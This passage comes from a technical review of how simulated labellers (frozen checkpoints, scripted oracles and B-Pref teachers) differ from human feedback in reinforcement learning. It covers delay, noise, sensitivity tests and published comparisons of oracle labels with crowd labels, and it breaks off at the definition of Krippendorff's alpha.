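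The objection probably doesn't explain everything. People's demonstrations scored 1.91 and their interventions 3.16 under the same value function, and people have no obvious reason to prefer the reference policy's solution only when demonstrating. However, interventions begin in more awkward states, where the value estimates may be worse. Researchers could test the objection directly by restoring the state at each takeover, letting the person and the reference policy each finish the task from there, and counting the steps. They could also train several reference policies that use different solutions and score each action by the best of them.

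Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, interpret corrections more cautiously. A correction may be an acceptable recovery from a bad position rather than what the person would have done from the start, so they assume only that the person preferred it to what the robot was about to do. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, they found that these preferences were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. This suggests that a correction can be informative without being optimal, though the result doesn't establish how good the corrections were.

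If a checkpoint prefers the same grasp as the learner, an experiment using it as the labeller would not reveal the harm done when a person's feedback favours a different grasp. In a likely example of this harm, Mandlekar and colleagues' algorithms did worse with 300 demonstrations from several people than with 200 from one proficient person. They attribute the difference to lower quality and a mixture of solutions. To reproduce the conflict, a researcher could count the grasps from each side in the human data and choose a set of checkpoints with the same mix.

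### Late answers

A checkpoint can label an action immediately, but human feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds later, according to earlier research that MacGlashan and colleagues cite. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. They set COACH to apply feedback to the action from 0.2 seconds earlier. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to the game Minecraft in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) and found that a delay of just over a second worked. Both teams chose delays that suited their task and trainers, so neither figure is a general human reaction time.

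Delay may also harm some types of feedback more than others. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested 20 people on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Ten people approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and ten suggested its next one. Both groups had half a second to respond at each step. The suggestions were correct almost twice as often as the ratings.

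Bignold and colleagues think delay is a likely reason. If the car should accelerate to the right for 20 steps in a row, a suggestion to go right that arrives one step late is still correct 19 times out of 20. But if the car pushes left and then right, a late "no" meant for the first action will punish the second. Most wrong suggestions came in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, which supports this explanation. However, the researchers did not vary the delay, and judging each action may just be harder than following a rule about which way to push.

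A simulated labeller that responds immediately could therefore make rating-based algorithms look better than they would with people. The missing delay is one of the easiest differences to fix. The researcher can compute each action's label as usual but deliver it several steps later, drawing the delay at random from a plausible range. If adding the delay reproduced the gap between ratings and suggestions, it would also support Bignold and colleagues' explanation.

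*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plots feedback from 50 evaluators on three games. People gave very different scores to behaviour that looked nearly identical at different moments in the same recording. Delay might contribute to this pattern, but changing standards or inconsistency could also produce it. A frozen checkpoint gives identical behaviour the same score, so a learner trained only with one would never have had to handle this variation.

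### Feedback that tapers off

MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as a session went on. This would happen if feedback depended on the learner's current policy, because the advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, but fatigue would also reduce feedback. The dog experiment is stronger evidence of policy dependence than this decline, because fatigue wouldn't make trainers punish a step they had earlier praised.

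The evidence on fatigue is limited. In the Mountain Car study, participants continued until they thought the car had learned or grew tired of giving advice, so stopping was not clear evidence of fatigue. In the robot-arm study, people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue alone. They may have missed more early on because they were still learning what to expect from the robot. Neither study shows how people behave over many hours of labelling.

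If the learner got worse again, a trainer whose praise had tapered off would probably respond to the new failure, while a fatigued one might miss it. A researcher could test this by deliberately making the learner fail late in a session. An advantage-based labeller tapers automatically and responds again if the learner gets worse. But to simulate fatigue, the researcher has to make the labeller miss more responses over time, and these studies don't provide a rate.

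Bignold and colleagues also found that 66.22% of the ratings were positive, which they interpret as a bias towards praise. This figure alone doesn't establish a bias, because unbiased raters would give about the same share of praise to a car that was right two-thirds of the time. To measure any bias, a researcher would have to compare how often people respond to correct and incorrect actions. A simulated labeller could then skip some of its criticism at the measured rate.

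### Teaching with a plan

A person can also use feedback to teach a task in stages. In the robot trials by MacGlashan and colleagues, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. Animal trainers call this lure training. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that had to be taught in stages.

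The results describe individual sessions with a trainer who knew how the algorithms worked, so they don't show how often ordinary people teach this way. If they often do, a checkpoint labeller could hide the advantage of an algorithm that can benefit from staged teaching. Changing the checkpoint's skill, delay or response rate would not fix this, because it was never rewarded in training for improving another agent. A researcher could write the stages of a lesson by hand and use a different checkpoint for each, but the teaching strategy would then be the researcher's.

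## Changing the labeller to see which results depend on it

A simulated labeller can differ from people in its skill, errors, delays and many other properties, and no researcher can correct every difference. It is easier to find out which ones affect the results. In a sensitivity test, the researcher repeats the same comparison of algorithms while changing one property of the labeller, and checks whether the same algorithm still performs best.

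Let J<sub>A</sub>(ℓ) be the average final success of learners trained by algorithm A with labeller ℓ, and J<sub>B</sub>(ℓ) the same for algorithm B. The researcher follows the difference:

$$\Delta(\ell) = J_A(\ell) - J_B(\ell)$$

A weaker labeller may lower both scores. The conclusion that A is better survives as long as Δ stays positive.

### When the winner changes

Suppose algorithm A copies the labeller's corrections, while algorithm B treats them as hints about what to try. A researcher trains ten learners with each combination of algorithm and labeller and gets these invented results:

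| Labeller | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect policy | 96% | 88% | +8 |
| Checkpoint with 60% success | 66% | 80% | −14 |
| Another checkpoint with 60% success, from a separate training run | 77% | 78% | −1 |

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of each difference is √(6²/10 + 6²/10), or about 2.7 points. The differences of 8 and 14 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference of 1 point is too small to distinguish from it.

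B's higher average over the three labellers, 82% against about 80%, doesn't justify calling it the better algorithm, because the average depends on which labellers the researcher happened to include. Replacing the last checkpoint with a second perfect policy would put A ahead. The researcher can claim that A did better with perfect corrections, that B did better with one of the checkpoints, and that B's success varied less from labeller to labeller. The two checkpoints succeed equally often, so something else must explain why A scored 11 points higher with one than with the other. The checkpoints may fail at different stages of the task.

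How much the change of winner matters depends on how close it is to the success rate of human supervisors. If they complete the task in about 75% of attempts, the researcher should add checkpoints at that level, because the winner changes somewhere between 60% and 100%. A change that occurred only below a 20% success rate would matter much less.

### Better and worse corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on skill. They grouped their corrective policies into four tiers by success rate and trained learners with each tier, using three random seeds:

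| Tier | Lift | Can | Square | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% | 71% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% | 81% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With perfect corrections, most of the algorithms quickly reached a high success rate, and those that imitate corrections were competitive. One of these, HG-DAgger, trains the learner to copy the supervisor's actions during takeovers. The imitation methods fell behind as the corrections got worse. Q-OIL, which the paper introduces, did best with imperfect corrections, and its lead was largest in the low tier.

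This pattern fits how the two algorithms learn. HG-DAgger's only target is the corrections, so a learner that copies a poor supervisor well will also copy its failures. Q-OIL learns from the task's reward, which is 1 for success, and adds a bonus of 0.025 for each step taken under the supervisor's control. The bonus encourages the learner to explore what the supervisor did, but has less influence as takeovers become rarer. Q-OIL also keeps a separate value estimate without the bonus, so that the bonus doesn't spread back to the steps before a takeover and reward the learner for getting into trouble.

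The tiers don't represent the same skill on every task. The medium checkpoint for Can succeeds more often than the high one for Lift. Because the published comparison averages over the three tasks, it shows a trend but not the success rate at which imitation stops being competitive. Only three of the nine imperfect checkpoints have success rates (58%, 60% and 68%) within the 50–70% range that the researchers chose to represent people. Moving up a tier also replaces one policy with another, which may have different habits as well as more skill. A researcher could separate the effects of skill and habits by using several checkpoints from separate training runs in each tier.

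### Experts trained on less data

Luo and colleagues also varied the skill of the corrective policy, but they trained each policy on existing recordings of the task instead of using checkpoints. They made weaker policies by training on less of the data, and used one of four learning algorithms depending on the task. Sparse recordings may make these policies weak in different situations from a checkpoint, whose weaknesses come from too little practice, so applying the results to checkpoint labellers is an inference.

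One of their tasks, Pen, requires a simulated robotic hand to turn a pen to a target position. These were the learners' success rates:

| Level of the corrective policy | RLIF, value-gap gate | RLIF, random gate | HG-DAgger, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88% | 43% | 74% |
| About 40% | 81% | 34% | 29% |
| About 10% | 64% | 28% | 9% |

When takeovers are random, which algorithm does better depends on the supervisor's skill. HG-DAgger does much better than RLIF at the 90% level and much worse at the 10% level, and at the 40% level the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. RLIF learns from when the supervisor takes over, so it loses useful information when the timing is random, whereas HG-DAgger can still copy good corrections. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because HG-DAgger's supervisor was in control for 85% of the steps and the paper doesn't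 give the corresponding rate for RLIF's results.

RLIF did best on Pen at every skill level when it had the value-gap gate. With its other gate, which triggered when the learner's action was too different from the corrective policy's, it scored 73%, 60% and 29%. HG-DAgger was never paired with the value-gap gate, so the paper's main comparison changes both the gate and the algorithm. It supports the claim that RLIF with a value-gap gate beats HG-DAgger with its usual gate, but doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each change.

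### Skill and judgement together

Changing one property at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. The walking-robot experiment by Luo and colleagues, already described for a weak corrective policy, also included a strong one (100 is again expert performance):

| | Good value function | Poor value function |
|---|---|---|
| Strong corrective policy | 109 | 79 |
| Weak corrective policy | 103 | 34 |

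Replacing only the corrective policy in the best combination with a weaker one lowered the learner's score by 6 points, and replacing only the value function with a poorer one lowered it by 30. If these effects added up, the learner would score 73 with both changes, but it scored 34. Good corrections may partly make up for badly timed takeovers, and a learner with neither good corrections nor good timing has little to learn from. The size of the extra drop is uncertain because the score with only the poorer value function, 79, had a reported spread of 50 points either way between runs.

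The combination is also realistic, because a person who is new to a task may both perform it badly and fail to notice when the robot is going wrong. A test that lowers only the skill of the corrections, but still uses a fully trained value function to decide when they happen, could make an algorithm look safer with novices than it is.

Testing every combination of labeller properties soon becomes impractical. With six algorithms, three tasks and three seeds, each labeller requires 54 runs. Suppose a researcher wants to try three settings for each of five properties. Changing one property at a time takes 11 labellers and 594 runs, while trying all combinations takes 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 labellers and 13,122 runs. A reasonable compromise is to change each property alone first, then test combinations of the properties that had a large effect and of those that probably go together in people.

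### Imperfect teachers in B-Pref

Sensitivity testing has an established place in research on pairwise preferences. In 2021, Lee and colleagues objected that earlier studies had simulated people as perfect judges of the true reward, and built their benchmark, B-Pref, around several kinds of imperfect judge. All of them are scripted oracles, which B-Pref calls teachers. The probability that a teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

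$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^2\right)}$$

Here H is the number of steps in each clip, and r<sub>t</sub><sup>1</sup> and r<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> are the true rewards at step t. With β = 1 and γ = 1, this is the plain Bradley-Terry model. A larger β makes the teacher more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives less weight to the early part of the clip. The software can also flip an answer with probability ε, discard a pair, or call two clips equally good. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in a single respect:

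| Teacher | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Minimum reward | Discards a pair if neither clip earns enough |
| Equal | Minimum difference | Calls clips equally good if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

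Stoc makes fewer errors as the difference between the clips' total rewards grows, while Mistake is wrong 10% of the time regardless. Stoc is wrong 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but only 0.7% when they differ by 5. Even with a setting of 0.9, Myopic gives early steps little weight. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts only 0.6% as much as the last (0.9<sup>49</sup>).

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE adds a period of exploration before the first question and reuses old experience more efficiently. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments. Both algorithms performed fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often poorly with Stoc and Mistake. A researcher who used only the perfect teacher could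 therefore pick the right algorithm and still greatly overestimate how well it would work with people who make mistakes.

Learners did not always do best with Oracle, the perfect teacher. On Quadruped, a difficult task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, they did better with Skip or Equal. Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and a reward function fitted to such answers may exaggerate trivial differences. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the result for Equal, which can label such clips as tied.

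Researchers still run tests of this kind. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, studied agents that learn a collection of skills, such as running and doing backflips. The labeller names the type of behaviour in each clip or marks it as irrelevant. They used simulated labels in their main experiments and ran further tests with labellers that made mistakes, were short-sighted or forgot things.

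Hussonnois and colleagues also reduced the number of labels from 1,400 to 400, 100 and 40. Skill quality fell with fewer labels. But when each agent tried a randomly chosen skill without further training, even the agents trained with 40 labels did better than agents trained by ComSD, a method without human feedback. Labelling therefore helped even when there were few labels, at least when the labels were simulated.

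### Noise in different types of feedback

B-Pref covers only preferences. Metz and colleagues added errors to all six types of feedback in their simulation, using a single noise level, written here as η, to keep the amounts comparable:

- **Ratings** receive a random error with a standard deviation of 10η points, limited so that the result stays between 1 and 10. At η = 0.2, the standard deviation is 2 points.
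- **Comparisons** use rewards that the software has randomly altered, so most of the wrong answers occur when two segments are close.
- **Descriptions** receive an error that is proportional to the range of rewards.
- **Demonstrations** receive small changes to their states and actions, in proportion to how much these normally vary.

In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, simulated running and walking tasks, noise weakened the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward. The drop was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. For demonstrations, the correlation was already low without noise, and noise affected it less. In HalfCheetah, descriptions were also robust to noise when the researchers used the reward models to train agents.

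Moderate noise sometimes produced better agents, particularly with corrections, even though it made the reward model less accurate. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise acts like label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less certain answers, and that clearly different pairs then influence the reward model more. Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing did not help when B-Pref's teachers gave wrong answers. The two observations are compatible because softening correct but overconfident labels is a different problem from repairing incorrect ones.

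Types of feedback with the same η can still differ in how hard they are for a person to give. Descriptions tolerated noise best in the simulation but could be the least reliable type in practice, because people would struggle to give accurate ones. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is simple and recommend fitting it to measurements of people.

To test how a checkpoint's repeated errors affect an algorithm, a researcher should replace the expert with a weaker checkpoint instead of adding random noise.

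### One labeller or many

Large labelling projects use many people, who may differ in both accuracy and taste. To simulate such a group, Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, created 100 scripted annotators for each task with B-Pref's formula. They drew each annotator's settings at random:

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Consistency, β | 1, 5 or infinite |
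| Weight on earlier steps, γ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Chance of a flipped answer, ε | 0 to 0.2 |
| Difference below which clips count as equal | 0 to 0.2 |

Each annotator was equally likely to be chosen to give a label. The researchers tested PEBBLE with a perfect teacher and with this group. PEBBLE performed worse with the group, and they report that their new method restored the lost performance. The method holds the reward model's internal representation close to a fixed distribution, which keeps inconsistent labels from causing large swings in the predicted rewards.

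Such a group can be less varied than it looks. Xue and colleagues store each answer with the two clips but not with the annotator's identity. If the software picks a new annotator for every pair, the learner receives answers with the average probability

$$\bar{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} P_k(1 \succ 2)$$

where P<sub>k</sub> is annotator k's probability of preferring clip 1. A single noisy labeller with these averaged probabilities would produce the same data. Suppose two clips differ by 1 in total reward, each value of β is equally common, and γ is 1. The three kinds of annotator are right 73%, 99% and 100% of the time before flips, which averages 91%. With an average of 10% of answers flipped, the group is right about 83% of the time. The learner can't tell whether those answers came from 100 annotators or from one who is right 83% of the time on such pairs.

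The comparison with a perfect teacher also changes both the accuracy and the number of labellers, so it can't isolate the effect of variety among them. A better test would compare the group with a single labeller of the same average accuracy.

The number of labellers matters more when each has lasting habits. Suppose five checkpoints grasp an object from the left and five from the right, and one checkpoint controls each takeover from start to finish. A learner that imitates both groups may steer between the two grasps and miss, a conflict that doesn't arise when the same checkpoint controls every takeover.

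To test for such an effect, a researcher could give the learner the same number of corrections from all ten checkpoints together and from each one alone. If algorithm A wins with every individual checkpoint but loses with the group, disagreement among the checkpoints is probably responsible. If A loses with only one checkpoint, that checkpoint may have an unusual weakness.

### Human traits missing from every simulation

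A result can hold with every simulated labeller and still fail with people if all the labellers lack the same human trait. The six teachers in B-Pref and the 100 annotators in the study by Xue and colleagues all judge a clip by the true reward earned in it. In the earlier box-packing example, they would tend to prefer the clip that earned more points, while a person may judge by regret and prefer the clip with no wasted movements. Drawing more annotators from the same ranges would not add any who judge by regret.

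Frozen checkpoints all leave out some of the same features of human feedback, so switching between them can't show whether a result depends on those features. For example, people may give less praise as the learner improves, but a frozen checkpoint's standards stay fixed. TAMER could therefore outperform other methods with checkpoints at four skill levels and still do badly with people.

If changing the labeller changes which method wins, and the difference is larger than the variation between runs, this shows that the conclusion depends on the labeller. An unchanged result is weaker evidence, because it rules out dependence only on the properties tested, over the range tested. For example, varying a checkpoint's success rate from 42% to 100% doesn't show what a half-second delay would do.

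A result that holds across different simulated labellers is more informative if researchers use measurements of people to choose which properties to vary and over what ranges. These properties include the delays, fading praise and different solutions discussed in the previous section. The labellers will still lack any trait that nobody has yet measured in people.

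## Comparing simulated labels with human labels

The most direct way to check a simulated labeller is to have people label the same clips, train learners on each set of labels, and compare both the labels and the learners. Most published comparisons of this kind use scripted oracles, which pick the clip with the higher true reward, so they give only indirect evidence about checkpoint labellers.

Findings about what the true reward leaves out should also apply to checkpoints, since checkpoints usually learn from the same reward. The measured rates of agreement apply less well, because a checkpoint adds its own errors, and one that labels using a value function may also account for things an oracle misses.

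### An oracle against a crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared an oracle with a crowd on three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to stand, walk or run. For each task they trained policies on the true reward, on a reward function fitted to the oracle's preferences, and on one fitted to the crowd's. They used ten random seeds for each.

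Every policy trained for 500,000 steps. Those that learned from preferences received ten rounds of feedback, one every 20,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good or answer that they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs that most people couldn't judge. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to update the reward function. Over the whole study, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

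The score compares each policy with one trained on the true reward:

$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_t^{\text{pref}}}{r_t^{\text{true}}}$$

The numerator is the true reward that the policy trained on preferences earned at training step t, and the denominator is what the policy trained on the true reward itself earned at the same step. A score of 1 means that the two policies earned the same true reward.

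| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Learners trained on oracle labels and learners trained on crowd labels performed almost equally well during the ten rounds of feedback. Afterwards, the oracle-trained learners did better on every task. The gap was largest on standing, where the crowd-trained learners barely improved.

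Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to choose between clips once the behaviour is close to the target, but their data don't clearly support this. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers also remark at one point that the choice seems to have become easier.

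The timing suggests another explanation, because the gap opened after the last round of labels, when the policies trained for 310,000 more steps without any new ones. Christiano and colleagues had already shown that training without new labels can go wrong even when the existing labels contain no errors. When they collected all their oracle labels at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. In the walker study, the reward functions learned from the crowd's labels may have become unreliable sooner than the oracle's as the policies moved away from the labelled behaviour. Further rounds of human labels after step 190,000 would help to separate the two explanations. If the gap then closed, that would indicate that the crowd could still guide the learner.

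### Why label agreement and performance can come apart

The first round gives a cleaner comparison than the later ones. No learner had received any feedback yet, so the crowd and the oracle labelled the same clips. The researchers trained a separate set of policies on these labels alone, for 20,000 steps:

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with crowd labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
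| Score with oracle labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Label agreement | 71% | 75% | 58% |

The crowd's labels did better on all three tasks. The difference in score was smallest for running, which had the lowest label agreement, and largest for walking, which had the highest. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels need not agree closely for policies to perform alike. However, three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the running scores may be close because training was so short. Even a policy trained on the true reward has probably barely begun to run by that point, so another policy can match it without much skill.

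There are still good reasons to expect agreement and performance to diverge. One is that the crowd called some pairs equally good, which the oracle never did in this round. Each of these pairs counts as a disagreement, even though the two labellers did not prefer opposite clips. If the crowd called 20% of pairs equal and the oracle matched it on 90% of the others, label agreement would be only 72%.

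Ties also make the reward function less likely to exaggerate trivial differences, which may be why some learners in B-Pref did better with a teacher that reports ties. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's ties explain its early advantage. A researcher could test this by having the oracle in the walker study also report a tie when two clips are nearly equal.

Some disagreements also matter more than others. Suppose an oracle disagrees with people on 30 of 100 pairs, and each of those 30 shows two nearly identical strides. A checkpoint disagrees on only five, but in each of those it prefers the clip in which the body falls over. The checkpoint's labels could teach the learner to fall, while the oracle's would probably still teach it to walk, even though the checkpoint agrees with people much more often.

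A related experiment shows that agreement among people doesn't guarantee useful labels either. The researchers ranked the first-round pairs by how strongly the 50 people agreed and trained new policies on different selections of 100:

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement among people | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement among people | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

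Pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results, but those with the highest agreement did worse than a random selection on two of the three tasks. Perhaps people agree most on pairs with an obvious winner, which provide little information about harder cases. Validating a simulated labeller only on pairs that people find easy would likewise reveal little about how it performs on harder ones.

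### Does this justify using oracles for development?

Metcalf and colleagues state in their abstract that the results justify using synthetic labellers to develop preference-based methods and to ablate them (remove components to see which ones matter). They are more guarded at the end of the paper, where they warn that conclusions drawn with synthetic labellers may not hold with people, but consider the conclusions likely to hold until the final round of feedback.

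The study's measure of success favours the oracle, because the same true reward determines both the oracle's answers and the score. Part of the late gap could therefore come from a difference between what people wanted and what the reward measured, which makes the crowd's early lead more impressive. The researchers noticed that the policy people had taught to walk was actually running, since both feet left the ground at once, and this may reflect such a difference.

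The human labels were also unusually reliable. Suppose each person independently picks the better clip 60% of the time. The majority of 50 people is then right in about 90% of cases. People share some of their mistakes, so the true benefit is smaller. But collecting 50 answers per pair is too expensive for most experiments, so an oracle that resembles a crowd's majority may be a poor model of the single contractor who labels a typical run.

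The claim about ablation goes furthest beyond the evidence. It holds only if a component that helps with an oracle also helps with people, and the study tested only one learning method, based on PEBBLE. A component that learns from ties, for example, would look useless in an ablation with an oracle that never reports a tie, but it could matter a lot with labels from the crowd.

The results support using an oracle to check that a method of this kind learns at all and to estimate roughly how it will perform while feedback continues, but not to predict its final performance. On the standing task, the learner trained on the oracle's labels reached 0.96, while the one trained on the crowd's labels reached 0.61.

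### What people are told to look for

An earlier comparison found smaller differences overall, with some large exceptions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained learners on either 700 human comparisons or 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle comparisons. Human labels were typically 50–100% as efficient as oracle labels. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to those from about 3,300 oracle labels. Possible reasons for the gap include labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and their uneven labelling rate, which could leave too many labels on similar behaviour.

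On Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to move, human labels did significantly better than the oracle's. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which helped more than the true reward's own bonus for staying upright. Human labels also did better on the driving game Enduro. A learner that drives at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the learner with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

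Each human result came from a single run, while each oracle result was an average of three or five runs. The differences on individual tasks are therefore uncertain, although the explanations for Ant and Enduro are plausible.

Instructions probably also affected the results of *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), which compared human and oracle labels on pairs of three-second clips and found that the two disagreed often on every task. In one pair, a four-legged robot was trying to reach a goal in a maze. The oracle preferred the clip in which the robot ended closer to the goal, although it had flipped over. The person preferred the other clip. In another pair, the oracle failed to penalise a walking robot for falling.

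The researchers gave the labels themselves, under written instructions to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal, and a hopping robot that landed unsteadily even if it had travelled further. Some of the disagreement therefore came from instructions that deliberately departed from the reward. A different group with different instructions could agree with the oracle either more or less often.

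A checkpoint labeller might handle the maze example better than the oracle did. A robot on its back will rarely reach the goal, so an accurate value function should give that state a low value however close the goal is. A labeller that chose the clip with the more valuable final state would then pick the same clip as the person. This is an inference from how value functions work, since Kim and colleagues did not test such a labeller. It also assumes that robots fell often enough during training for the checkpoint to learn what usually follows.

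### Results that depend on the learning method

Kim and colleagues also trained learners on both sets of labels, using three kinds of reward model. A simple network scored each step from the current state and action. An LSTM, a network with memory, also took account of earlier steps. Their own model, Preference Transformer, used memory and gave more weight to the moments that seemed most important. They trained the learners on stored recordings, with eight runs for each result. These are the average scores:

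| Tasks | Labels | Simple network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Oracle | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Oracle | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the hopping and walking tasks, a researcher would choose the LSTM based on oracle labels but Preference Transformer based on human labels. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted labellers can mislead. They attribute the difference to people judging behaviour in context, which a step-by-step reward misses but their model can represent.

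The winner changes because of one of the four datasets in that group. On a set of hopping recordings that mixed expert and half-trained behaviour, the LSTM beat Preference Transformer by 47 points with oracle labels and lost by 30 with human labels. Results on this dataset varied widely between runs, with a standard error of about 17 points on each difference. Without this dataset, Preference Transformer beats the LSTM with both kinds of label, averaging about 94 against 85 with oracle labels and 89 against 82 with human labels. The simple network's score also drops mainly on the hopping datasets.

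The robot-arm tasks were Lift and Can, on which other researchers have used checkpoint labellers. On these tasks, each reward model scored only 3 to 5 points lower on average with human labels than with the oracle's. The differences were larger on some individual mazes than in the maze averages. On one large maze, Preference Transformer scored 42 with human labels and 23 with the oracle's, while on another it scored 20 with human labels and 45 with the oracle's.

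Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, repeated this kind of comparison with about 100 paid workers, none of whom had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. They used three learning algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, each with a simple reward network and a transformer similar to that of Kim and colleagues. Averaged over nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, with three runs each, the scores were:

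| Algorithm | Reward network | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the source of the labels made almost no difference to the average. With TD3BC, the average was 23 points higher with oracle labels than with human labels under the simple network, but 8 points lower under the transformer. A researcher who tested only one of these combinations could conclude that oracle labels are equivalent to human labels, much better, or somewhat worse.

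Even with IQL, similar averages over tasks don't mean that the labels were interchangeable. With the transformer, crowd labels raised the score on one hopping dataset from 37 to 68 and lowered it on another from 64 to 23.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on five Atari games, learners trained on crowd labels scored higher than those trained on simulated labels in every game. The difference was tiny in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, considerable in Qbert (about 11,300 against 8,200) and large in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0). Christiano and colleagues found the reverse in Qbert. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues trained on stored recordings of the game, so their learner didn't have to discover from scratch how to get past the first level.

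Their driving tasks avoid the problem of scoring learners by the reward that produced the oracle's labels. The oracle read a hand-designed reward with eight factors, while the researchers measured how often the car completed its task:

| Driving task | Oracle labels | Crowd labels | Trained on the reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 55% | 62% | 71% |
| Left turn | 52% | 70% | 53% |
| Handling a car that cuts in | 81% | 80% | 85% |

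On the left turn, training on crowd labels produced a better driver than training on the reward. This fits the suspicion that scoring by true reward can hide what human labels contribute, although each figure again comes from only three runs.

The researchers in this study showed crowd workers five labelled examples with explanations, and discarded labels from those who did poorly on clips that experts had already labelled. In a trial on the left-turn task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The comparison therefore applies to trained and filtered workers, and a checkpoint or oracle that matches them may not match people who receive only a sentence or two of instructions.

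### Replacing one person on a panel

A simulated labeller's 71% agreement with human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. If two people give the same label to 95% of pairs, the simulated labeller is a poor substitute for a person. If they agree on only 70%, the simulated labeller matches human labels about as often as another person would.

In the substitution test, several people label the same items, and the researcher measures their agreement. The researcher then replaces one person's labels with the simulated labeller's, measures agreement again, and repeats this for each person. If agreement falls, the simulated labeller agrees less with the rest of the panel than the people it replaced did.

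Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, ran such a test on language-model agents that handle customer-service tasks. Their software instructs an agent to do a task twice, once better and once worse on some criterion such as friendliness, and labels the first version as the better one. Two panels of three people each judged 75 of these pairs without seeing the instructions. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's α:

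$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

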